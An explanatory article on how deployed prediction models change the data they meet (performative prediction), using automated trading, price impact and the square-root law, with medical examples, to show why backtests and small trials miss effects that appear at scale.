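# How deployed AI models change their own environment, and why scale matters: the case of automated trading

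## How a deployed model can change the data it meets

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, currencies and other assets, choosing the orders themselves. These programs handle more than half of the trading volume in US shares, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Financial World of AI*. Some follow rules that a person wrote, while others use a machine-learning model, a formula whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) a computer has fitted to past data.

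A bot that uses such a model might have learned from several years of price records that a certain pattern of trades in one hour tends to come before a price rise in the next. One morning the pattern appears while the share price is $100.00. The bot forecasts a price of $100.10 an hour later and buys. Its order takes the cheapest shares on offer, and the next ones cost a little more, so the price is now $100.01. These figures are invented, but the sequence is ordinary. A small part of the rise has happened because the bot forecast it. The bot may later learn from the record of that morning, which includes a price change that would not have happened if the bot had not traded.

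An *interaction effect* is a change in a system caused by the model deployed in it (this is different from an "interaction term" in statistics). Concern about such effects is older than machine learning. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the activity it was meant to predict, and that economic theory and statistics alone could therefore never make forecasting work (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Reach is important to his argument because a forecast changes nothing if nobody acts on it.

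### The assumption that the data ignore the model

Each example that the bot learns from is a pair. One half, x, is what the bot can see at a given moment, such as recent prices and trading volumes. The other half, y, is what happens next, here the price change over the following hour. The *data distribution*, D, gives the probability of every such pair. During *training* a computer adjusts the parameters until the model's forecasts fit past pairs. *Deployment* begins when people or machines start to act on the forecasts. A *loss* function ℓ scores each forecast f(x) against the outcome, for instance by squaring the error, and the model's *risk* is the loss to expect on average:

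Risk(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where the pairs (x, y) come from D.

Designers don't have the whole distribution, so they minimise the average loss over the examples they have and hope that it is close to the risk. This hope depends on the assumption that the model's new data will come from the same distribution. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives this as the default assumption for ordinary training.

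The model appears only once in the formula, inside the loss, and the data distribution D stays the same whatever the model forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as "an immutable data-generating process impervious to any model's predictions", which is a reasonable assumption for a bot that only watches the market. Once the bot trades, the data pairs depend on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) represents this dependence by replacing D with D(θ), the distribution that results when people make decisions with a model whose parameters are θ. The model now affects both the loss and the distribution, so its error after deployment is a different quantity from its error on past data.

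### External and induced shift

Any change in the data distribution over time is a *distribution shift*, and most shifts are not caused by the model. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a crash-prediction system that learned from summer driving and then meets snowy roads. This is an *external shift*, because the snow would have fallen with or without the model. The shift is also external when a central bank surprises investors and prices swing for a week in ways rarely seen in the bot's training data.

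*Induced shift* is a change in the data a model meets, caused by the model's own outputs. Krueger and colleagues call it "auto-induced distributional shift", and researchers following Perdomo and colleagues use the term "performativity". The bot's one-cent push is a small example.

Real data nearly always contain both. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the distribution at time t as a mixture:

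D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

Here D(θ) is the part of the data that responds to the model, P_t is the part that drifts for outside reasons, and α_t is the share of the mixture that comes from P_t, from 0 (all of the data responds to the model) to 1 (none of it does). For a bot with a few thousand dollars, α_t is presumably very close to 1. But the formula takes α_t as given and doesn't tie it to the amount of money behind the model, so it can describe an effect of scale without giving a reason to expect one.

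### Which inputs arrive, and what follows from them

A second distinction cuts across the one between external and induced. In *covariate shift* the model meets different inputs, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays as it was: the probabilities of x change, and the probability of y given x does not. In *concept shift* that relation changes, so that the same x now leads to a different y. (Dive into Deep Learning introduces concept shift more narrowly, as a change in what the labels mean. The wider sense, which Krueger and colleagues use, suits trading better.)

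Suppose one of the bot's inputs is the price change over the past ten minutes. Each time the bot buys, it raises that number slightly, so it encounters recent rises more often than they occurred in its training data. This is an induced covariate shift. The bot more often has to act on inputs that were rare in training, even if a given rise is still related to later prices in the same way as before.

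Concept shift can occur with the earlier pattern that used to come before a rise of ten cents. If several bots have learned it, they all buy within seconds of its appearance and the price jumps at once, leaving a rise of only three cents over the following hour. The pattern is now worth less but looks the same as before. A model that learned the old structure can therefore "fail quietly", as Chicago Booth's *Taking AI Out of the Vacuum* puts it, because nothing in its inputs shows the change. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) describes trading agents that earn excess returns from price patterns "while modifying the very patterns they aim to exploit".

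One cause can change both a model's inputs and how those inputs relate to the outcome. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a hypothetical lender whose model links Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. The lender starts making loan decisions based on footwear, applicants find out, and soon they all wear Oxfords. The inputs have changed, and Oxfords no longer predict repayment.

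### Malfunctions and opponents

A malfunctioning bot can also move prices. If a programmer swaps a plus for a minus, for example, the bot might buy whenever its model forecasts a fall. The Future of Life Institute warns that a small glitch of this sort "could send shares plunging", and the mistaken orders would enter the price record like any others. An engineer could solve this problem by correcting the sign. The bot in the $100.01 example had no coding error to fix. Its forecast was sound, it sent the order its designers intended, and the price moved because somebody bought.

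Opponents are harder to separate from induced shift, and the formal literature does not separate them. Perdomo and colleagues treat *strategic classification*, in which people alter their own data to get a better decision from a model, as a special case of their framework. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise includes the case of bank customers who adjust their finances to game a credit model until it stops working. This makes sense mathematically, because D(θ) only pairs each model with the data that result from it, whatever the mechanism.

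To mislead a model, an opponent needs a motive and some knowledge of the model. A rival who works out that the bot buys whenever large buy orders appear could post such orders, let the bot push the price up, sell to it and then cancel the orders. Keeping the model secret is a decent defence against that rival, but it doesn't prevent the one-cent push in the opening example, because the people who sold to the bot knew nothing about it and weren't trying to mislead it.

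### When the shift helps and when it harms

Krueger and colleagues argue that induced shift is not bad in itself, giving the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the driver brakes in response, the predicted collision does not happen. Scoring the system by how many of its predicted collisions occur would therefore give it a lower score the more collisions it prevented.

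The same mechanism could kill people if a hospital relied on a model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that acted on the forecast would have sent asthmatics home, removing the care that had made the forecast true. More of them would have died, and the new records would have shown an induced concept shift, with asthma now linked to higher risk.

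That did not happen. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which on one dataset had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor.) The team still chose logistic regression. It had also picked up the asthma pattern, but a person could see the weight on asthma and change it. The team knew several ways to correct the asthma pattern in the networks, but could not tell how many other patterns like it the networks contained.

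If the hospitals had gone ahead, the deaths would at least have shown up as forecasting errors. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case in which the harm does not show up that way. A clinic wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The clinic therefore withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, and they die even sooner. This widens the survival gap that the model predicted, so its AUC, a measure of how well it separates patients who die sooner from those who live longer, holds steady or improves.

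A model's accuracy can also fall because its deployment helped patients. If doctors start to treat high-risk patients whom nobody treated before, and the treatment works, many of the predicted bad outcomes don't happen and the AUC can fall. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result for a deliberately simple setting, with a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody. In that setting, a model whose stated probabilities match the real frequencies both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, so it is useless for deciding on treatment. Accuracy after deployment therefore doesn't show whether a shift was good or bad. To judge that, somebody has to measure what the deployment was meant to improve, which is survival in a hospital and profit at a trading firm.

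### Orders, liquidity and price

*Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use an order book to match buyers with sellers. An *order* is a commitment to buy or sell up to a stated amount at a stated price or better, and the *order book* is the set of all orders not yet matched. The highest price offered by a buyer in the book is the *bid*, and the lowest price a seller in the book will accept is the *ask*. The gap between them is the *spread*, and the point halfway between them is the *mid-price*, which is often treated as the asset's current price.

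A *market order* is matched immediately, while a *limit order* waits in the book. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) describes limit orders as providing liquidity and market orders as removing it. *Liquidity* is how much people can trade at once without moving the price far. Gould and colleagues say it is difficult to define formally, and instead use three properties that the economist Albert Kyle named in 1985: how little it costs to buy and quickly sell again, how large an order it takes to move the price by a given amount, and how fast the price recovers from a random shock.

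They also give the example of a small order book with a bid of $1.50 and an ask of $1.53. A buyer who wants three lots (a lot is the smallest amount the market allows) takes everything on offer at $1.53, which raises the ask to $1.54 and the mid-price from $1.515 to $1.52. A buyer who wants five lots also takes everything at $1.54, which raises the mid-price to $1.525. The order for three lots moves the price by about 33 *basis points* (hundredths of one per cent), and the order for five moves it by about 66. The bot in the opening example forecast a rise of 10 basis points, of which it caused 1 itself.

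Whether one basis point is noticeable depends on *volatility*, the typical size of a price's swings over a given period. Analysts usually measure it as the standard deviation of the price's percentage changes. If a share moves by 50 basis points in an ordinary hour, no one would notice the bot's effect on a chart.

### The claim about scale

This suggests that a deployed model's effect on its own data is negligible when the deployment is small and substantial when it is large. A bot that trades thousands of dollars can safely assume that its trades don't move prices. That assumption fails for a bot that trades hundreds of millions, and also for thousands of small bots that buy on the same signal, even though each alone would have little effect. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) covers both situations with one quantity, the *adoption share* m, which is the fraction of capital, traffic or users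 that acts on a model's outputs. Adoption share is separate from the model's sophistication. Schmitt points out that past data may be an adequate test of a very complex model if little capital trades on it, while a simple model with enough capital behind it can greatly change what it predicts.

It is unclear what "large" means in this claim. An order that barely affects the order book for a big company's stock could empty the book for a tiny company's, so the amount of money cannot be the right measure by itself. The asthma case also fits the claim badly, because one hospital using one model is a small deployment by any count of users, yet the effect on an asthmatic sent home as a result would have been as large as any effect can be. The claim may hold for markets, where each order combines with many others to form a single price, but fail where a model's output decides what happens to one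 person.

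## How a trade moves the price, and why size matters

*Price impact* is the price change that an order causes. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. Whether a bot can ignore its own effect on the market depends on how price impact grows with order size, and researchers have measured this relationship on many millions of orders.

### Why an order moves the price

Part of the effect is mechanical, because a market order to buy uses up the cheapest offers in the order book. Other traders then post new offers, some at the old price and some higher. How far the price has moved a minute later depends on how quickly they post these offers and at what prices.

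A large order can't be filled all at once, because too few shares are on offer. The orders displayed in a stock at any moment usually total about 1% of a day's trading volume (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2018, *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact*). A bot that wants to buy 10% of a day's volume therefore splits its purchase into many small *child orders* and sends them one after another. Researchers call the series a *metaorder*, and they usually mean its total size when they write about the size of an order.

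The rest of the effect comes from what other traders infer. Someone who sells to a steady buyer can't tell whether the buyer has learned something about the company or is only investing this month's pension contributions. Since the buyer might know something, the seller has reason to ask for a higher price, so the price can rise even when the buyer knows nothing.

Some evidence for this comes from Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where traders can announce an order's direction, size and duration before it starts. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, compared 465,000 of these announced orders with 4.3 million large orders that traders had split up without announcing them. The announced orders moved the price by about 10 basis points (bp) less while they ran, and the change that remained afterwards was about 5 bp smaller. This is what one would expect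 if announcing an order suggests that the trader has no secret to protect. But traders choose which orders to announce. Barone and Lillo found a similar gap among traders who used both methods, which accounts for differences between traders but not for differences between one trader's orders. Offers also gathered on the side of the order book that had to absorb an announced order, so the extra offers may explain part of the gap.

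### Kyle's linear model

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, turned the story about inference into a formula. An insider knows what an asset is really worth, v, and buys an amount x. Noise traders buy a random amount u for reasons unrelated to the asset's value (negative amounts are sales). Market makers, who take the other side of these trades, see only the total, x + u. They set the price equal to their best estimate of v given that total. If v and u follow bell curves, the price is

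p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

where p₀ is the price before trading and λ, which economists call *Kyle's lambda*, is the price change per share.

The insider expects to pay p₀ + λx per share, and so to make a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. This is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The market makers know that the insider reasons in this way, and only one value of λ is consistent with both sides' behaviour:

λ = s_v / (2s_u)

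Here s_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value, which measures how much the insider might know that the market makers don't, and s_u is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. Suppose s_v is $1 and s_u is 100,000 shares. Then λ is $1 per 200,000 shares, so an order to buy 10,000 shares raises the price by 5 cents and an order to buy 20,000 raises it by 10 cents. An order of the same size from a bot with a worthless forecast would raise the price just as much, because the market makers can't tell it from the insider's.

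Price impact in this model is linear, so an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. It is also permanent, because the market makers have changed their estimate of the asset's value and have no reason to change it back.

### The square-root law

Measured impact grows more slowly than this. For large orders, four times the size roughly doubles the impact. The usual formula is the *square-root law*:

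impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the size of the order and V is the asset's daily trading volume, in the same units. σ is the asset's daily volatility, and Y is a constant near 1. (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, give 0.5 as the commonly reported value. Estimates vary, partly because researchers measure volatility in different ways.)

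This formula measures an order's size relative to daily volume, which allows comparison across assets. An order for $10 million is 1% of daily volume in a stock that trades $1 billion a day, and half of daily volume in one that trades $20 million. The formula does not include the time an order takes, so a bot that accounts for 0.1% of trading until it has bought its shares should have about the same impact as one that buys the same number of shares at 1% of trading and finishes ten times sooner. Bouchaud and colleagues consider this the more surprising part of the law.

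*The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) lists shares, futures, currencies, options and Bitcoin among the markets where studies have found the square-root pattern. These studies found it both before and after high-frequency traders began providing most of the liquidity.

### Temporary and lasting impact

Impact usually peaks near the end of an order and then fades. *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren, Thum and colleagues, 2005) separates the part that fades from the part that lasts by comparing three prices: the price just before the order, the average price the trader paid, and the price half an hour after the last trade. The change from the first price to the third is the *permanent impact*. The *temporary impact* is the amount the trader paid to get the shares quickly, beyond the permanent impact that had already built up, which on average was half of its final amount.

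For a purchase of 10% of a day's volume in IBM, the fitted model gives a permanent impact of 20 bp, however long the purchase takes. The temporary impact is 22 bp if the buyer finishes in a tenth of a day and 8 bp if the buyer takes half a day. The total cost, which includes half the permanent impact, is 32 bp for the fast purchase and 18 bp for the slow one. With Y = 1 and IBM's volatility at the time, the square-root law gives an average cost of about 33 bp at either speed. The two formulas give costs of roughly the same size, but buying more slowly reduces the cost only in the fitted model.

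Price impact that lasts half an hour may not be permanent. Bouchaud and colleagues describe impact as decaying to a small fraction of its peak, and to nearly zero if the trader had no information. *Markets never forget*, a column in Risk.net, argues instead that impact can keep prices away from an asset's fundamental value for a long time. Even the part that fades stays in the price record that models learn from, as a rise followed by a fall.

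### One forecast at five sizes

Suppose a stock trades $1 billion a day with a daily volatility of 200 bp, and Y is 1. A bot correctly forecasts a rise of 10 bp, so each dollar it invests earns a tenth of a cent before trading costs. The bot's cost is the amount by which its own buying raises the price it pays. If the price rises with the square root of the amount bought so far, the average cost per dollar is two thirds of the final impact. Its profit is then

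profit = Q × (a − ⅔ × Y × σ × √(Q/V))

where a is the value of the forecast per dollar, here 10 bp.

| Order size | Final impact | Average cost | Value of forecast | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.6 bp | 0.4 bp | $10 | $0.42 | $9.58 |
| $1 million | 6.3 bp | 4.2 bp | $1,000 | $422 | $578 |
| $2.5 million | 10 bp | 6.7 bp | $2,500 | $1,667 | $833 |
| $5.6 million | 15 bp | 10 bp | $5,625 | $5,625 | $0 |
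| $100 million | 63 bp | 42 bp | $100,000 | $422,000 | −$322,000 |

Profit peaks at $2.5 million, where the final impact equals the value of the forecast. Beyond that, each additional dollar traded costs more than it earns, and at about $5.6 million profit falls to zero. The forecast is equally good in every row, but the $100 million trade loses more than three times what the forecast was worth.

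A strategy's *capacity* is the amount it can trade before its own price impact uses up its profit. In this example, capacity is about $5.6 million per trade, but a sensible manager would stop at $2.5 million. *The market impact of large trading orders* gives limited capacity as the reason savvy hedge funds stop taking new money once they reach a certain size.

Capacity is sensitive to the inputs. The best order size is V × (a/(Yσ))², so if the forecast were worth 20 bp, the best order would be four times as large and the profit eight times as large. With Y at 0.5, the best size would be $10 million. The example leaves out fees, the spread and the cost of selling the shares. If selling cost as much as buying, the best size and the capacity would both fall to a quarter of the figures above. The example also treats the 10 bp as fixed, although strategies tend to lose value once other traders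 copy them.

These limits apply to one trade in one stock. A firm with equally good forecasts for 500 such stocks could put $2.5 million into each, or $1.25 billion in total, and still make money on every one, as long as buying one stock didn't move the others. Hundreds of millions of dollars is therefore a dangerous amount for a bot to trade in one stock, but may be manageable when spread across a market.

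### Why small trades are negligible

Under the square-root law, impact per dollar is highest for small orders, which seems to contradict the idea that small trades don't matter. In the example, the $10,000 order moves the price by 0.6 bp, and an order 10,000 times as large moves it by only 100 times as much, so the small order has 100 times the effect per dollar.

It is still too small to matter to the bot. The stock typically moves by about 55 bp in half an hour for other reasons, which hides a push of 0.6 bp, and the average cost of 0.4 bp barely reduces a forecast worth 10 bp. Large orders are costly because the bot pays the impact on every dollar it trades. Total cost is the amount traded times the average cost, and the average cost grows with the square root of the amount, so total cost grows as size to the power 3/2. Between the first row of the table and the last, the order and the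 dollar value of the forecast both grow 10,000-fold, while the cost grows a million-fold, from 42 cents to $422,000.

Under the square-root law, price impact grows more slowly as orders get larger, but large orders still become unprofitable. The claim about scale therefore doesn't depend on impact growing faster with order size.

### Tests of the exponent

The square root is the power 1/2, and Kyle's linear model corresponds to the power 1. Researchers test the square-root law by estimating this power, called the *exponent*, from data.

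Almgren and colleagues started from 682,562 orders that Citigroup had executed in US stocks between December 2001 and June 2003, and kept the 29,509 that were large enough and suitable for their model. Temporary impact grew with an exponent of 0.600, with a standard error of 0.038, so they rejected a square root, which would be an exponent of 0.5. But they measured how temporary impact depends on the rate of trading, while the square-root law concerns the total amount traded. Schmitt cites this paper in support of the square-root law, which overstates how well the two agree. For permanent impact the exponent was 0.891, with a standard error of 0.10, and they chose to treat it as 1, partly for a theoretical reason. If lasting impact followed a square root, a trader could buy in many small orders, each with a large effect for its size, then sell everything in one big order with a smaller effect,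 and profit from the price changes those orders caused.

Their data also show that impact is hard to see. The model explained less than 1% of the variation in costs between orders. Most of the rest came from ordinary price movements, so the price was almost as likely to fall during a buy order as to rise.

Most later studies used the records of one bank or fund, which may not be typical, and their exponents ranged from about 0.4 for options to 0.7 for Spanish shares. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, instead used every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that let them follow each trading account. They treated an account's consecutive market orders in the same direction on the same day as one large order, and estimated a separate exponent for each liquid stock. Because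 the exchange reassigned the codes in 2015, they counted stocks separately before and after the change, which gave 2,299 estimates.

The exponent averaged 0.489 across stocks, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To test whether the differences between stocks were real, Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices that obeyed an exact square-root law, keeping the real timing of the orders. Their method also gave an average of 0.489 on the simulated data, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so nearly all the variation between stocks could be sampling error. The exponent averaged 0.493 across 1,293 active traders, whose strategies presumably differed a great deal. The constant in front of the square root averaged 0.842 across stocks, with volatility measured as the gap between the day's highest and lowest price.

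This is strong evidence, though it comes from a single exchange. Sato and Kanazawa had to guess which trades belonged together. They also left out days when price limits or trading halts took effect, so the result applies to ordinary days and not, for example, to spirals of automated selling.

Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, pieced together orders in Apple shares from 178 days of anonymous data and found that a square root fitted their price impact much better than a straight line. But Vasaikar fixed the exponent at 1/2 in advance, so the evidence from the United States is weaker in one respect, because it can't show that 0.5 fits better than, say, 0.6.

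### Very small and very large orders

Bucci and colleagues examined about 8 million orders that institutions placed in US stocks between 2007 and 2010. Price impact grew roughly with the square root of order size for orders between 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Below 0.1%, it was roughly proportional to size, as in Kyle's model.

In the worked example, 0.1% of daily volume is $1 million. If impact is linear below that size, the $10,000 order moves the price by about 0.06 bp, a tenth of the figure in the table, and the high impact per dollar of tiny orders largely disappears. The $2.5 million order is within the range where the square-root formula fitted, so the best order size doesn't depend on whether impact is linear for smaller orders.

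It isn't clear whether the linear range is real or where it begins. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) assigned public trades to imaginary traders and found that impact follows a clean square-root law for orders as small as 0.0005% of daily volume. Below that, the data were noisy. *Co-impact* (2018) reports a third pattern, in which measured impact levels off above zero for orders smaller than about 0.01% of daily volume. It explains this by noting that several funds often buy the same stock at once, sometimes for the same investor. A researcher who looks at one small order then credits it with a price rise that all of them caused. *Co-impact* finds that the square-root law applies to the combined order. By that reasoning, 10,000 bots that each buy $10,000 of the example stock on the same signal should move its price by about 63 bp, the same as one bot buying $100 million.

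Bucci and colleagues found large orders, those above 10% of daily volume, difficult to interpret. Almgren and colleagues did not trust their model beyond a few per cent. The $100 million order in the table is at the edge of the measured range, and the formula is an extrapolation for anything larger.

### Why the law holds

Researchers don't agree on why price impact grows with the square root of order size. One family of theories derives the exponent from how order sizes are distributed. If these theories are right, stocks with different distributions should have different exponents. Sato and Kanazawa tested two such theories on the Tokyo data and found no correlation between the predicted exponents and the measured ones.

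The *latent order book* theory starts from the orders that traders intend to place but haven't posted. Few people are waiting to sell just above the current price, because anyone happy to sell there has probably already done so. More are waiting further up. If the amount waiting at a distance y above the price is L × y, for some constant L, then the total up to that distance is ½Ly². A bot that wants to buy Q must push the price up until this total equals Q, which gives y = √(2Q/L). Buying four times as much therefore pushes the price only twice as far.

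The theory also predicts linear impact for small orders, but in its original form it predicts a change to a square root only when the order is about as large as all other trading during the same period. Bucci and colleagues found the change much earlier, at about 0.3% of that trading. They proposed that fast traders, who account for most of the volume, quickly pass on what they buy, so only a small group of slow traders really resists a persistent buyer. The adjusted theory fits their data very well, although they chose the crossover point to make it fit. Bouchaud and colleagues, who favour the latent order book, say that later work on Tokyo data has cast doubt on adjustments of this kind.

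A simulation supports a similar conclusion. Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law*, built an artificial market with an exponent of 0.549 and then removed one feature at a time. When large traders stopped splitting their orders, the exponent fell to 0.324. When the researchers removed the market makers who refill the order book, it fell to 0.386. Removing price limits or trend-following traders made little difference. This suggests that the square-root law needs both splitting and refilling, at least in a market built like theirs. Their simulated order book had a different shape from Tokyo's, which could affect the numbers.

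Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, starts instead from the fact that price changes are hard to predict. Prices move roughly like a random walk, in which the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. If other traders adapt so well that prices remain a random walk with or without any particular trader, then that trader's impact must also grow with the square root of the number of child orders.

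Bouchaud and colleagues object that this concerns the wrong quantity. A random walk typically ends up some distance from its start, but it is as likely to go down as up, so its average movement is zero. The square-root law describes an average movement in the direction of the order. It also requires each child order to move the price less than the one before, as if other traders knew when the series had begun, which they can't tell from anonymous trades. Bonart answers that other traders learn to recognise a regular stream of orders from the same source. If so, a single large order that comes long after the trader's previous one should not follow the square-root law. Bouchaud and colleagues work at Capital Fund Management, whose orders often come weeks apart. The firm's records don't seem to support the prediction, and the group is now checking them again.

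## Why past data and small trials miss the effect

In the worked example, a forecast that makes money on a $10,000 order loses money on a $100 million order. Testing the forecast on recorded prices would not reveal this, because those prices stay the same however much the bot would have bought. A live trial with $10,000 orders would probably miss it too, because ordinary price movements would hide the orders' effect on the price.

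### Historical risk and deployment risk

Schmitt gives separate names to two errors that are easy to confuse. *Historical risk* is a model's expected error when it only watches and nobody acts on its forecasts. *Deployment risk* is its expected error when traders act on its forecasts at adoption share m. If H is everything the model can see and Y is the outcome, then

R₀(f) = E[ℓ(f(H), Y)], where the market ignores f

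Rₘ(f) = E[ℓ(f(H), Y)], where traders act on f at adoption share m

Γₘ(f) = Rₘ(f) − R₀(f)

The difference, Γ, is the *feedback gap*. It is positive when deployment makes the forecasts less accurate and negative when deployment makes them more accurate. The gap measures forecasting error, not profit, so a bot whose buying pushes the price towards its forecast can have a negative gap and still lose money.

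A test on past data estimates R₀. It is a good guide to Rₘ only if the gap is small, and Schmitt proves a bound on the gap over a single step:

|Γ| ≤ L × E[κ(H) × |A|]

Here A is the size of the bot's trade, κ is the most that one unit of trading can shift the distribution of outcomes, and L is the most that the loss can change when the outcome changes by one unit. If the loss is the absolute error, L is 1, and the average error can't change by more than the average price impact. That limit is 0.6 bp for the $10,000 order, which is negligible next to the errors of any real forecast, and 63 bp for the $100 million order. The gap could therefore be large for the bigger order, though the limit doesn't prove that it is.

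This is a precise version of the claim that designers can ignore a small deployment's effect on its environment, but they have to know κ to use it.

### Why past data can't reveal the feedback coefficient

Schmitt's first theorem uses a simple market:

Y = μ(H) + βA + ε

Here μ(H) is the part of the outcome that H predicts, ε is noise, and β is the *feedback coefficient*, the change in the outcome per unit traded. If the bot has only watched, A is zero in every record. The records then look exactly the same whether β is 0, 1 or −5, and more years of data don't help. The deployment risk does depend on β. With squared error it is

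Rₘ(f) = R₀(f) − 2βE[A(f(H) − μ(H))] + β²E[A²]

If the forecast is right on average, f equals μ, the middle term disappears, and the gap is β²E[A²]. Trading then makes the forecast less accurate whichever sign β has, and trading ten times as much makes the gap a hundred times as large. (If impact followed a square root instead of a straight line, the gap would grow in proportion to the size of the trade.)

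The theorem doesn't show that feedback is large in any real market. It also describes records in which the bot's trades never vary, whereas real price records contain many other people's trades, which researchers have used to estimate price impact. A designer can use those estimates, but any reassurance that feedback is small then comes from them and not from the bot's own backtest.

### How the better forecaster can become the worse one

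Designers often use past data to choose between models, and Schmitt's second theorem shows how deployment can reverse the choice. H follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and with nobody trading the outcome is H plus noise. One forecaster predicts H, which is the best possible forecast. A cautious one predicts only 0.25H. When traders act on a forecast cH, they use up part of the move before the forecast period begins, much as the bots in the earlier example left only three cents of a ten-cent rise. The outcome becomes

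Y = H − γmcH + ε

where γ is the strength of this crowding effect. The expected squared error is (c(1 + γm) − 1)² + σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Schmitt's illustration sets γ to 1.35 and σ to 0.5.

| Adoption | Error of the historically best forecaster | Error of the cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| about 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 0.48 |

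At adoption 0.1, the best forecaster's error has risen by only 0.02 and is still far below its rival's, so a designer would see no reason to worry. At adoption 0.8, its feedback gap is 64 times as large and its error is nearly three times its rival's. The two forecasters have equal error where γm = (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6.

The cautious forecaster predicted too small a move, and it wins because its followers' trading shrank the move towards that prediction, not because it had better information. Each forecaster is also tested in a different market, the one its own followers create. Schmitt defends this as the right comparison, since a firm that picks a model also picks the market that results.

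The number 1.35 is an illustration, not an estimate. If γ were below 0.6, the lines would not cross even at full adoption. The theorem covers one step, assumes a straight-line response and uses no market data, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not how often one happens.

### What random trades can reveal

The bot can learn about β by trading, but its ordinary trades are poor evidence. Suppose the price rises by 10 bp for the reason the bot forecast and by another 0.6 bp because the bot bought. Anyone who compares the hours when it bought with the hours when it didn't will find a difference of 10.6 bp, and may attribute all of it to the bot's buying.

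Schmitt's third theorem shows that random variation in the trades solves this problem. If a coin toss decides whether the bot buys, a standard regression recovers β, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of trades. But the theorem assumes a straight-line response and covers only trades up to a maximum size. The error bound depends on that maximum, so raising it from $10,000 to $100 million while the trial orders stay small makes the bound far too wide to be useful.

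### How many orders a trial needs

Imagine that the bot sends $10,000 orders in the example stock and tosses a coin each time to decide whether to buy or sell. After a day, it records how far the price has moved in the order's direction. Other influences cancel out on average, but each record still contains a day's ordinary movement, about 200 bp. The number of independent orders it needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (200 / impact in bp)²

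The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Under the square-root law, the impact is 0.63 bp before rounding, so the trial needs about 785,000 orders, which would take over 3,000 years at one order per trading day. A firm that traded 500 such stocks, with a separate coin toss for each, would need about six years. For the $100 million order, with an impact of 63 bp, about 80 orders are enough.

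The total traded is the same in both trials, about $7.9 billion, because under the square-root law the number of orders falls exactly as fast as their size rises. But based on the earlier table, price impact on these trades, which are chosen by coin flip, would cost about $330,000 in the small trial and $33 million in the large one.

Measuring the price sooner after each order reduces the number of orders needed, because less noise builds up. The small trial needs about 60,000 orders with a half-hour window and about 2,000 with a one-minute window. But a short window measures only the immediate impact, not how much of it remains later. If impact is proportional to size for small orders, as Bucci and colleagues found, the $10,000 order moves the price by only 0.06 bp, and the full-day trial needs 78 million orders.

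Real trials are much smaller. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes Alpha Arena, a public contest in which six AI models each trade $10,000 of real money. Such a contest can compare the models' profits but can't measure their price impact. Even with 1,000 randomised orders, the margin of error would be ±12 bp, so a trial could find "no significant impact" when the true impact was larger than the 10 bp forecast.

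Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, reach a similar conclusion for yes-or-no outcomes. They assign predictions at random and test whether the outcomes differ. If predicting a rise increases the chance of one from 50% to 51%, their formula gives a sample size of about 19,000 cases per group, and even then the test would catch the effect only about half the time. In their simulations, the test still missed small effects with 10,000 cases per group.

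### What extrapolation has to assume

Suppose a firm did finish the 785,000 orders and measured an impact of 0.63 bp. For an order 10,000 times as large, the impact would be 63 bp if it grows with the square root of order size, but 6,300 bp, or 63% of the share's price, if it grows in proportion to order size. A trial with one order size can't show which is right, so the firm has to assume how impact grows. It must also assume that sellers will keep refilling the order book, and that other traders will treat a far larger buyer as they treated the small one.

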